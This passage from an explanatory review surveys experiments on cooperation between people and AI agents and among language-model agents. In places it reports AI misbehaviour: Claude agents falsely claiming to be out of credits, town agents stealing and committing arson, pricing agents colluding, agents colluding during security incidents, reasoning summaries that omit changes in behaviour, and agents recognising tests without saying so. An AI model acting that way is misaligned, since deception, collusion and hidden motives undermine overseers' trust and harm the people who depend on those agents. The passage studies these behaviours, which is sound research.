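In nearly all the experiments so far, every player was a program. But people also play against AI agents, share groups with them and send them to play on their behalf. These arrangements affect people's behaviour differently, and the most cooperative agent isn't always the most helpful.

### A chatbot as the other player

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people at two British universities play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Of these, 180 knowingly played with GPT-5.2, and the other 54 played one another. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other player got nothing. After each round, there was an 80% chance of another. Everyone played seven games, each with a different person or a new copy of GPT-5.2 with no memory of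 earlier games.

The table gives the share of people's own choices that were cooperative.

| Partner and chat | First round of each game | All rounds | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 58% | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 89% | 85% | 83% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 83% | 76% | 80% |

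When people played with GPT-5.2, a single conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. In Dvorak and Fehrler's 2024 study of human pairs, which used the same payoffs, chatting before every round raised cooperation by about 11 points more than a single chat did. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people use later chats to repair relations after a defection, and that there was little to repair in games with GPT-5.2. The model cooperated in the first round of roughly 90% or more of games, whatever the chat arrangements. When cooperation broke down in games without chat, the person had defected first 99.6% of the time.

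Those defections lost people points. GPT-5.2 played roughly like tit-for-tat, and against tit-for-tat the expected score is 30/(1 − 0.8) = 150 points for a person who always cooperates and 37 + 17 × 0.8/0.2 = 105 for one who always defects. People without chat learned something from experience, as the share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. With chat, that share started near 80% and hardly changed.

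Perhaps some people expected the machine to defect. If a player thinks the partner will either play tit-for-tat or always defect, cooperating is the better choice only if the chance of tit-for-tat is above 27%. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask participants what they expected, so they can't tell whether people defected because they expected the machine to defect or because they wanted to exploit it.

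They also estimated which strategies best fitted people's choices.

| Strategy | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | Another person, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Others | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

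The last two columns suggest, though not strongly, that people reciprocate with other people but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. Always cooperating, tit-for-tat and grim trigger produce the same moves until somebody defects, and only 16% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and regular chat came after a defection, so few of those rounds can help distinguish the strategies.

Location also complicates these comparisons, because the people who chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster, while those without chat and those with human partners played in Birmingham. People also had 120 seconds to chat with GPT-5.2 but only 40 with another person. A difference between the two groups of students is unlikely to explain a 35-point gap, but it could explain much of the 8-point gap between human and AI partners, which was only borderline significant (p = 0.051).

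The paper's abstract says that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half their threats to punish. The figures behind this claim combine people's messages with GPT-5.2's. When chat was available every round, roughly 560 of the recorded exchanges included a threat to punish, and based on the paper's percentages, a person made the threat in only about 14 of them. Most of the empty threats therefore came from GPT-5.2, which also made most of the promises to cooperate if the partner did.

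### Bots that help people leave defectors

An agent can also influence how people treat one another. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, added simple bots to groups of 16 people who played a public goods game over a network. In each of 30 rounds, a person paid 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or paid nothing. After each round, the software let a few randomly chosen people cut a link or form a new one, and told them whether the other person had just cooperated.

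In most versions with bots, each person was linked to one bot that always cooperated. The bots differed in what else they did, and people did not know the bots were there.

| What the bots did | People cooperating, first round | People cooperating, last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65% | 36% |
| Offered a chance to make or cut a link with a random person | 67% | 68% |
| Offered a new link to a cooperator | 70% | 32% |
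| Offered to cut a link to a defector | 60% | 79% |

Bots that cooperated but offered no changes to the network made no material difference to how much people cooperated, and neither did bots that played tit-for-tat.

It is more surprising that the introductions to cooperators failed, but the payoffs help explain why. A cooperator with four neighbours, three of whom cooperate, pays 20 cents a round and receives 30, for a gain of 10. Cutting the link to the defector saves 5 cents, which raises the gain to 15. If a bot instead introduces another defector, the gain falls to 5 and the new defector collects 10 cents more a round. Introductions made without regard to behaviour therefore gave defectors more people to profit from.

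Part of the benefit came from having more chances to change partners. The bots raised the share of pairs that could change their link each round from 5% to 16%, and even random offers stopped the usual decline in cooperation. Only the offers to cut links to defectors raised cooperation above its starting level, and cooperators came to earn more than defectors only in those groups. As in the tournaments and lakes of earlier sections, cooperation lasted where free-riding was no longer profitable. Each version had just eight groups, but the individual choices within them differed clearly between the link-cutting design and all the others.

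Shirado and Christakis then tried one bot with links to five people. It followed these rules:

1. If a person it was linked to had defected, it left them and linked to a cooperator.
2. If the person had cooperated but had a neighbour who defected, it offered to cut that link.
3. If the person and all their neighbours had cooperated, it offered an introduction to another cooperator.

Groups with this single bot also cooperated considerably more than groups with no bot. By the later rounds, the bot was making introductions more than half the time. Offers of introductions had ruined cooperation when bots made them to everybody from the start, but they did no such harm when this bot made them only to people surrounded by cooperators.

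### Bots that make useful mistakes

A group can fail even when nobody gains by letting it down. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Shirado and Christakis studied such a problem, using a coordination game rather than a social dilemma. Twenty players in a network each chose one of three colours, and the group succeeded when no two neighbours had the same colour. Each player saw only their own neighbours, and everybody earned more the sooner the group finished.

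In a network game where players try to choose colours that differ from their neighbours', groups can get stuck. Everyone may have picked the colour that clashes with the fewest neighbours while one clash remains, and removing it requires someone to choose a worse colour temporarily. So Shirado and Christakis replaced three of the people with bots that usually chose the best local colour but sometimes chose at random. Groups of people alone solved 67% of their games within the five-minute limit. The study's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, gives the results for groups with bots.

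| Position of the three bots | Never random | Random 10% of the time | Random 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 60% | 85% | 50% |
| Random places | 45% | 55% | 50% |
| Fewest neighbours | 50% | 65% | 70% |

Only the design with 85% clearly beat groups of people alone, cutting the median time from 232 seconds to 103. When bots in the same positions never made mistakes, the people around them experimented less and groups stayed stuck for longer. Bots that were random 30% of the time unsettled the whole network. Bots that were random 10% of the time improved even the links between people who had no bot among their neighbours. But the more random the bots were, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours' actions, so an operator who chose by user ratings would have picked the wrong bot.

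The winning design, three well-connected bots with 10% randomness, had a p-value of 0.015, but a simple correction for having tried nine designs would raise it to about 0.14. A test across all the versions did find real differences between them, so this exact design needs confirmation more than the general idea does.

### Sending an agent to play for you

A person who delegates to an agent decides before the game and can't change that decision once it starts. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviours in the collective risk dilemma*, using the disaster game. Huynh and colleagues later found that most language models contribute about an equal share in this game whatever the risk. In the 2022 study, six players again had to contribute a total of 120 units over ten rounds, with a 90% risk of disaster if they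 fell short.

In one version, people chose from five ready-made agents. Three always contributed the same amount (0, 2 or 4), one contributed only if the others had given at least 10 in the last round, and one contributed only if the others had given 10 or less. In another version, people programmed an agent by setting its first contribution, a threshold for the others' contributions, and how much it gave when the others were above, at or below that threshold.

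| Who played | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Six ready-made agents that people had chosen | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents that people had programmed | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three programmed agents | 16 | 69% |

Earlier research had suggested that people act more selfishly when they delegate to other people. In one experiment described by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, people choosing someone to divide money for them tended to pick whoever gave away least. In the researchers' own experiment, few people programmed an agent that never paid. The researchers think that delegation works as a commitment. A person playing round by round may hold back when others do, out of anger or to wait for someone else to pay, but an agent carries on as programmed.

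The agents in the mixed groups came from groups that had succeeded in the programming version. The researchers expected these agents to lead people to pay more, but the success rate hardly changed. Groups made up entirely of agents did better, but with so few groups, that could also be due to chance.

A larger follow-up casts more doubt on whether agents help groups cooperate. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) had 460 people play in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% risk of disaster if the group missed it. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups that programmed agents reached the target (59%), compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves (84%). The gap came mainly from versions in which players could contribute any whole number from 0 to 4,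 where about half the groups using agents succeeded, compared with 91% of the groups playing for themselves. When the choices were 0, 2 and 4, success rates did not differ detectably.

With three choices, the groups that delegated contributed significantly more than groups that played for themselves. They averaged 92 units in the first game, which was above the target. But their totals varied widely, and a group that falls short with 78 units is no safer than one that contributes nothing. People who play for themselves can see a shortfall coming and add more in the last rounds, while programmed agents follow rules that their owners wrote before knowing the other agents.

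Terrucha and colleagues then announced an unexpected second game, in which owners could reprogram their agents. Owners whose group had failed raised their contributions much more than owners whose group had succeeded. Among groups playing for themselves, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded, though only seven groups had failed. Delegation may make it easier to recover from a failure, perhaps because an owner sees another agent's low contributions as a programming mistake rather than an insult.

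In both studies, payoffs were less equal when agents played for people. An agent programmed to make up for others' low payments keeps doing so, and its owner can't stop it until the game is over.

### Asking for a result without asking for a lie

The owners in these games had to state exactly what their agents would pay, but people often give vaguer instructions. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines to carry out tasks in which cheating earned more money. People asked for more cheating when they could do so by setting a general goal than when they had to tell the machine exactly what to do. They may be willing to type "earn as much as possible" even if they would never type "report a higher number than the true one".

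The tasks tested whether reports were honest, but no partner could respond to a false report by refusing to cooperate later, as they could in a repeated game. The result therefore doesn't show how vague instructions work when a reputation is at stake. The merchants in the previous section are in a similar position, though, because their agents kept prices high without being told to collude.

This may also help explain why delegation looks harmless in one line of research and harmful in another. An owner who has to write down "pay nothing in every round" must confront how selfish the plan is, while an owner who only sets a goal leaves the agent to work out the plan. None of these studies compared the two kinds of instruction in the same repeated game, which would be the obvious test.

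### Does it matter whether people know?

Psychologists use the term "machine penalty" for people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues in which people played games once, without communication. The players expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Several other studies that Anwar and Georgalos review also found less cooperation when people knew they faced an AI. *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game* mentions the same finding for a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

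Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty once people could chat, and they argue that communication removes it. Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no human pairs without chat. The closest comparison is with Dvorak and Fehrler's human pairs, who cooperated in 26% of rounds without chat, compared with 49% when people played GPT-5.2. This is the opposite of a penalty, although random errors in Dvorak and Fehrler's game made cooperation riskier. Anwar and Georgalos's experiment also can't isolate the effect of disclosure, because everyone who played the AI knew they were doing so.

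A cleaner test changes only what people know about the agent, not how it behaves. In the network game, Shirado and Christakis told some groups which neighbours were bots and which offers came from bots, and the offers to cut links to defectors still raised cooperation. In the colour game, they labelled the bots for another 340 people. According to the supplement, these groups took 153 seconds to finish, compared with 103 when the bots were hidden. The difference was not statistically significant, but with 20 games in each version the test could easily have missed a real delay. The average may also hide different reactions to the bots. One player reported concentrating on the people because the bots seemed to know what they were doing, while another kept changing colour to help the bots.

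These bots offered people a choice or picked a colour, so people needed little trust in them and didn't have to rely on their promises. A penalty for machines could therefore still matter when people have to decide whether to believe a machine.

People can also misjudge what an agent contributed. Fernández Domingos and colleagues studied mixed groups in which participants knew that some members were agents but not which ones. In groups that failed, 80% of participants thought the humans had contributed more, although the agents had contributed very slightly more. In successful groups, 48% thought so, although the agents had contributed about 8% more. The 80% figure comes from only 15 people, but it is consistent with the fairness ratings in Anthropic's employee market, which barely differed with the model that had done the bargaining. Most people whose agents had played for them said they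 would rather play themselves next time, though fewer said so if they had programmed the agent.

### What happens when the agent leaves

None of these experiments removed the agent and then measured how people treated each other. The network game with a single bot came closest. The bot moved to the edge of the network as cooperation grew, and Shirado and Christakis conclude that people had begun to maintain cooperation by themselves, but the bot was still making offers in the last round.

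Even if cooperation continued without the bot, the cause might be the structure of the network rather than a change in the people. A group that has cut its links to defectors keeps that structure for a while, whether or not anyone has become more cooperative. Moving the same people into a new network would show whether they had changed.

The second game in the experiment by Terrucha and colleagues doesn't answer the question either, because people who had delegated in the first game delegated again. Anwar and Georgalos's participants played a new copy of GPT-5.2 in every game and never played a person afterwards. In a footnote, Anwar and Georgalos cite Harrell and Traeger (2025) for evidence that behaviour in games with bots spills over into later games between people, but they don't say whether playing with bots made people more or less cooperative.

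## How far do these results hold outside the experiments?

Most experiments with repeated games between language models last 10 to 15 rounds. The experimenters usually state the payoffs, try only a few versions of the prompt and keep the same players throughout. A deployed agent may run for months alongside partners whose developers keep replacing their models, and no one tells it the payoffs. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 show how much such differences can affect the results.

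### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Some price-setting agents played 300 rounds, and agents in *The Memory Curse* played up to 500, but their narrow choice was the same every round. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more to do. The researchers work for Emergence AI, the company that built the simulation.

Ten agents live in a town with more than 40 places. They can talk, write blog posts, send each other credits, steal, punch one another and burn down buildings. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents vote on proposals at the town hall, and a proposal that wins 70% of the votes can change the rules, move resources or remove an agent. The initial rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The experiment ran for 15 days, which the paper describes as real time in one passage and simulated time in another.

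Akkil and colleagues compared five towns that differed only in the model behind the agents. In the table, crimes are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily for 15 days | Moderate number of votes, with real disagreement |
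| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose rapidly | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | No votes |
| All four models mixed | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most active, with the least agreement |

The town without crimes also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, a Claude agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down without help, although the town's accounts showed that it still had some. The Gemini town had three such cases. Lies were harder to count than crimes. In the mixed town, a language model flagged 28 statements as deceptive, but the records confirmed only 12, and some of the others were truthful reports of theft or arson.

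The Gini coefficient of credits was 0.48 in the Claude town, 0.51 in the Gemini town and 0.59 in the mixed town. These figures cover only surviving agents, and the highest possible coefficient depends on how many there are. It is 0.67 for three agents and 0.9 for ten. The mixed town was therefore much closer to its maximum than the Claude town was.

Models behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that less violent neighbours restrained them. But an agent surrounded by attackers also has more reason to retaliate, and the mixed town had only three Grok agents. The paper reports that Claude became slightly less law-abiding in the mixed town, but this is based on three offences in 8,168 actions, all by one agent. Agents with the same model in the same town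 also varied a lot. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 crimes, and the third committed 3.

All these figures come from one run of each town, though Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the broad pattern repeated. They have released the prompts and logs so others can check the results, but so far the evidence comes from the developer. They also used cheaper models instead of each company's best, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models would behave.

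### Did the first day predict the fifteenth?

According to Akkil and colleagues, small differences on the first day grew, and the towns had clearly diverged within a week. They consider early prediction a realistic goal, but they did not make and test any forecasts.

The town experiments give mixed support to the idea that early behavior predicts later outcomes. Every agent in the Grok town had died by the fourth day, so a forecast made after a week would only have described what had already happened. In the mixed town, a forecast that extended the early rise in crime would have greatly overestimated later crime.

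The five towns can't show whether the first day itself helps predict how a town ends up, because each had a different mix of models. If the Claude town is peaceful on both the first day and the fifteenth, the model may explain both, and the first day adds nothing once we know the model. A better test would be to run the same model perhaps 20 times, forecast each ending from the first day, and check whether these forecasts are more accurate than a guess based on the model alone. In the donor game, some Claude societies were generous and others stingy, which suggests that early differences can matter even within one model, but there were only five of these societies.

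### The same character in three layouts

Researchers can repeat a short game many times, which makes it easier to test whether a result depends on a detail of the prompt. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this by running each version of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

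The prompts gave the agents the character of a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff. The researchers wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, while trying to keep the meaning the same. In separate tests, they varied how the prompt described the game (in neutral, moral or risk terms) and presented past moves (as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics).

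In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated in 98.2% of their moves with the paragraph and 23.0% with the list. The table shows the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
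|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the character | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of past moves | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

All the differences in the first row are statistically significant, but in the last row only GPT-5.2's is. These results do not contradict *The Memory Curse*, which changed how many past rounds the agents saw, not how the prompt presented them.

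Layout had a much larger effect when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself than when it played simple programs such as tit-for-tat. Against four such programs, switching from the paragraph to the list changed cooperation by an average of 27 points. The effect was also larger when Claude and Gemini played copies of themselves, but smaller when DeepSeek did.

Retaliation can amplify a small change in behavior. Suppose a new layout makes a grim-trigger agent defect by chance in 5% of the rounds in which it would otherwise cooperate. Its cooperation rate falls from 100% to 95% against a partner that always cooperates. If two such agents play each other for ten rounds, the rate falls to about 65%, because one chance defection leads both to defect for the rest of the game.

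The reason the layout mattered is less clear. A list may draw more attention to the goal of maximising payoff, and several models in the study by Pal and colleagues defected almost constantly when the prompt stated that goal. The software also recorded a defection when it could not read a model's answer after one retry. A layout that produced more unreadable answers would therefore appear to reduce cooperation, though this is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points.

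This sensitivity to layout makes rankings of models unreliable. A model that cooperated 60% of the time with either layout would look less cooperative than GPT-5.2 in a study that used the paragraph and more cooperative in one that used the list.

Ye and colleagues answer the objection that thorough checks cost too much. They argue that a study needs strong checks only if it makes strong claims, and that researchers can concentrate on the details most likely to affect those claims. The cost is modest in a simple game, where testing three layouts on four models, with 30 runs of each combination, takes 360 games of ten rounds. Simulating 360 towns for 15 days each would cost far more.

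### Repeating the fishing experiment

Other researchers can also check a result by repeating the study. Researchers have reproduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents fish a lake, at least three times. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) ran the fishery three times for each model and setting. Every model that was also in the original study succeeded or failed as it had before. Three runs are few, but the outcomes were clear-cut. Most failing groups emptied the lake within two months, while successful ones lasted all twelve.

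Silverio, Chezan and colleagues (2026) found in *Reproducibility Study* that prompts with explicit numbers worked better than abstract ethical ones. This supports the suspicion that Piatti and colleagues' "What if everybody does that?" prompt helped largely because it gave agents the safe limit.

van Erven et al. found that models trained to reason did better at the lake than general-purpose models of similar size. In the public goods game with sanctions, by contrast, several reasoning models were the worst free-riders. The games may explain the difference, because foresight favours restraint at the lake, while a free-rider can go on sharing the pot. Even a well-reproduced result from one game may therefore not carry over to another.

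### Why did the agent cooperate?

Knowing why an agent cooperated helps predict how it will behave in a new setting. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) describes recent security incidents in which OpenAI's agents cooperated with one another, and some appeared to give up their own chance of success to help the group. These agents may have cared about the group, or they may have helped only because the others shared their goals. Only agents that care about the group are likely to keep helping when their interests conflict with those of the others.

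Perrault and Wilder propose changing one feature of a situation at a time and watching what the agent does.

| What the researcher changes | Example | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a return | Say that future partners will see the agent's choices | If it gives more, part of its generosity is self-interested |
| Kind of reward | Let it give its partner more enjoyable tasks instead of credits | If it still gives, hope of a return is a less likely reason |
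| How close the partner seems, but not how useful it is | Call an exact copy a "continuation" or a "fork" | A change suggests concern for the partner; no change settles nothing |
| How useful the partner is | Say that the partner has similar goals | No change counts against self-interest; a change settles nothing |

One test uses a simulated economy where each model pays 10 credits a round for computing and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. In one example, an agent with 9 credits chooses between two options that also affect another model, which has 20. Option A pays the agent 1 credit and the other model nothing, so after the charge they have 0 and 10, and both survive. Option B pays the agent nothing and the other model 100, so the agent falls to −1 and shuts down, while the other model has 110.

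An agent that cares only about its own survival chooses A. One that chooses B may care about the other model, or may expect it to use the credits for goals they share. Calling an exact copy a "continuation" in some trials and a "fork" in others helps to tell these reasons apart, because the copy could pursue the agent's goals equally well under either name.

GPT-5.6 Sol usually agreed to shut down to get its partner 10,000 extra credits when the partner was described as its "continuation", but almost never when it was described as a "fork". Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence of concern for partners that seem close to itself. But the descriptions differed by only one word, so this could also be another case of the sensitivity to wording that Ye and colleagues found.

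Sol gave other models more credits and enjoyable tasks when it was told that future partners would see its choices. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 did the same with less closely related partners. This suggests that both were partly seeking a good reputation. Claude Fable 5.1 hardly changed, which suggests that reputation was not its main reason for helping, but it was already generous to almost every partner and so had less room to give more.

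In another version, the models were told that they were in an evaluation that would be repeated many times and would score each model by the average number of credits it earned. Cooperating with copies can raise that average, and Fable began to favour copies of itself over other partners. Sol and GLM mostly kept more for themselves, even with copies.

The models' explanations did not always reveal these changes. Several shifts in Sol's behaviour were almost absent from the summaries of its reasoning, which adds to the doubts about whether an agent's written plans show its motives. Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend comparing explanations with choices. They also warn that their results may not predict what the same models would do elsewhere, because current models can behave very differently when given a different role or task description.

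### Has the model seen this game before?

An agent can also cooperate because it recognises the game from its training text, as Tewolde and colleagues suspected their models did in the prisoner's dilemma. Pal and colleagues renamed the moves, but a model might still recognise the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 from accounts of Axelrod's tournaments.

Perrault and Wilder did not test for recall, but a similar design could. An agent would play the delivery game from the first section against a partner that it knows will use grim trigger. The researcher would vary the chance of another week and present the game either as the famous story about two prisoners or as an unfamiliar story with the same payoffs. Cooperating earns the agent more when the chance is 0.9. At 0.4, the agent earns about 5.7 by defecting and 5 by cooperating, but defecting reduces the partner's payoff from 5 to about 0.7, so an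 agent that gives its partner's payoff more than about 15% of the weight it gives its own would still cooperate.

| Reason for cooperating | Famous story, 0.9 | Famous story, 0.4 | New story, 0.9 | New story, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the partner | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Self-interest | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| Recalled advice to cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Uncertain | Uncertain |

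Either concern or recall could explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B ignored the stated odds of the game ending, and we can't tell which from the famous story alone.

Curvo and colleagues moved the fishing game into a shared house, where the agents had to clear rubbish before the place became unlivable. The mathematics stayed the same, but more models succeeded. Of the 11 models tested in both versions, eight lasted the full 12 months in every run of the house game, compared with three in the fishing game. The agents in the house also discussed taking turns, which they had not done in the fishing game.

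Curvo and colleagues suggest that models may have learned in training that people share household chores. They also mention loss aversion, the tendency to try harder to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Whatever the reason, most of the models were not simply working out the best plan from the numbers. The comparison also shows that one new story is not enough to rule out recall, because the story can bring in associations of its own. A researcher would need to check that the agent behaved similarly across several stories.

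### Partners that react

In most of these experiments, the agent played with copies of itself, a fixed set of other models, or programs with fixed rules. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that people, companies and other agents change their behaviour in response to an agent once it is in use, an important effect that such tests miss.

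Suppose one of the delivery firms has a very forgiving agent, which cooperates after 60% of its partner's defections. Tested against a copy of itself, it earns 3 a week. Another firm that notices how forgiving the agent is can switch to one that always defects. From the second week, the defector averages 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 a week, more than it would earn by cooperating, and the forgiving agent averages 0.4. The test result was correct, but it no longer applies because the forgiving agent's partner has changed.

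Trivedi and colleagues also object to studies that find cooperation emerging among language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In these games, identifiable partners meet repeatedly under stable rules, and theory already predicts cooperation under those conditions. In real markets, agents may be anonymous or deal through intermediaries, and a company can retrain its agent or hide behind another firm. A bad reputation then matters much less, as with the seller who returns under a new name.

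Changing an agent's partners can change the outcome even if everyone stays identifiable. In the fishery, groups of DeepSeek-V3 and groups of GPT-4 Turbo both kept the lake going for 12 months. GPT-4o mini, playing with its own copies, emptied it in the first month. When Curvo and colleagues replaced one of the five agents in each group with GPT-4o mini, the DeepSeek groups still lasted 12 months, but the GPT-4 Turbo groups averaged 3.7. GPT-4o mini reduced its catch in both kinds of group after the others talked to it. An operator could not have predicted from the uniform groups which of the two models would keep the lake going with a weaker member in the group.

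Agents may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In the basic version of the simulated economy, GLM referred to an evaluation or artificial scenario in 19% of the responses that Perrault and Wilder sampled. When they told GLM outright in the prompt that it was being evaluated, the figure was still only 46%, so an agent may know it is being tested without mentioning it.

Known payoffs and fixed players do let researchers isolate causes. If cooperation collapses when only the layout of the prompt changes, the layout caused the collapse. The towns in *Emergence World* are more realistic, but their agents also react to live weather and news. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to trace behaviour to any one cause inside the simulation.

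Critics can reply that an experiment may isolate the effect of an incentive under one prompt and still reveal little about the incentive in general. Even the direction of an effect can depend on a detail, as with the "selfish" label that Han and colleagues tested at different payoff sizes. This is more a reason to vary the details than to abandon simple games, where varying them is easiest. But varying the prompt will not show what happens when partners adapt or leave, which requires experiments where they can do so.

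### What to check in a new study

Ye and colleagues propose an audit card on which researchers state their claim, decide in advance which changes should leave it intact, and then report whether it held. Readers can check much of this themselves:

1. **Game and models:** Which models played, for how many rounds, and did they know when the game would end?
2. **Repetition:** How many separate runs support each figure, and how much did they differ?
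3. **Wording:** Does the result hold when the prompt has the same meaning but a different layout, and when another model plays?
4. **Other explanations:** Did the researchers include a condition in which self-interest, concern for others and recall would lead to different choices?
5. **Measures:** Did they record payoffs and honesty as well as cooperation, and did they check automatic judgements against the moves or accounts?
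6. **Partners:** Could the other players adapt, leave or switch to a different model?
7. **Independence:** Who ran the study, and has anyone else repeated it or examined its logs?
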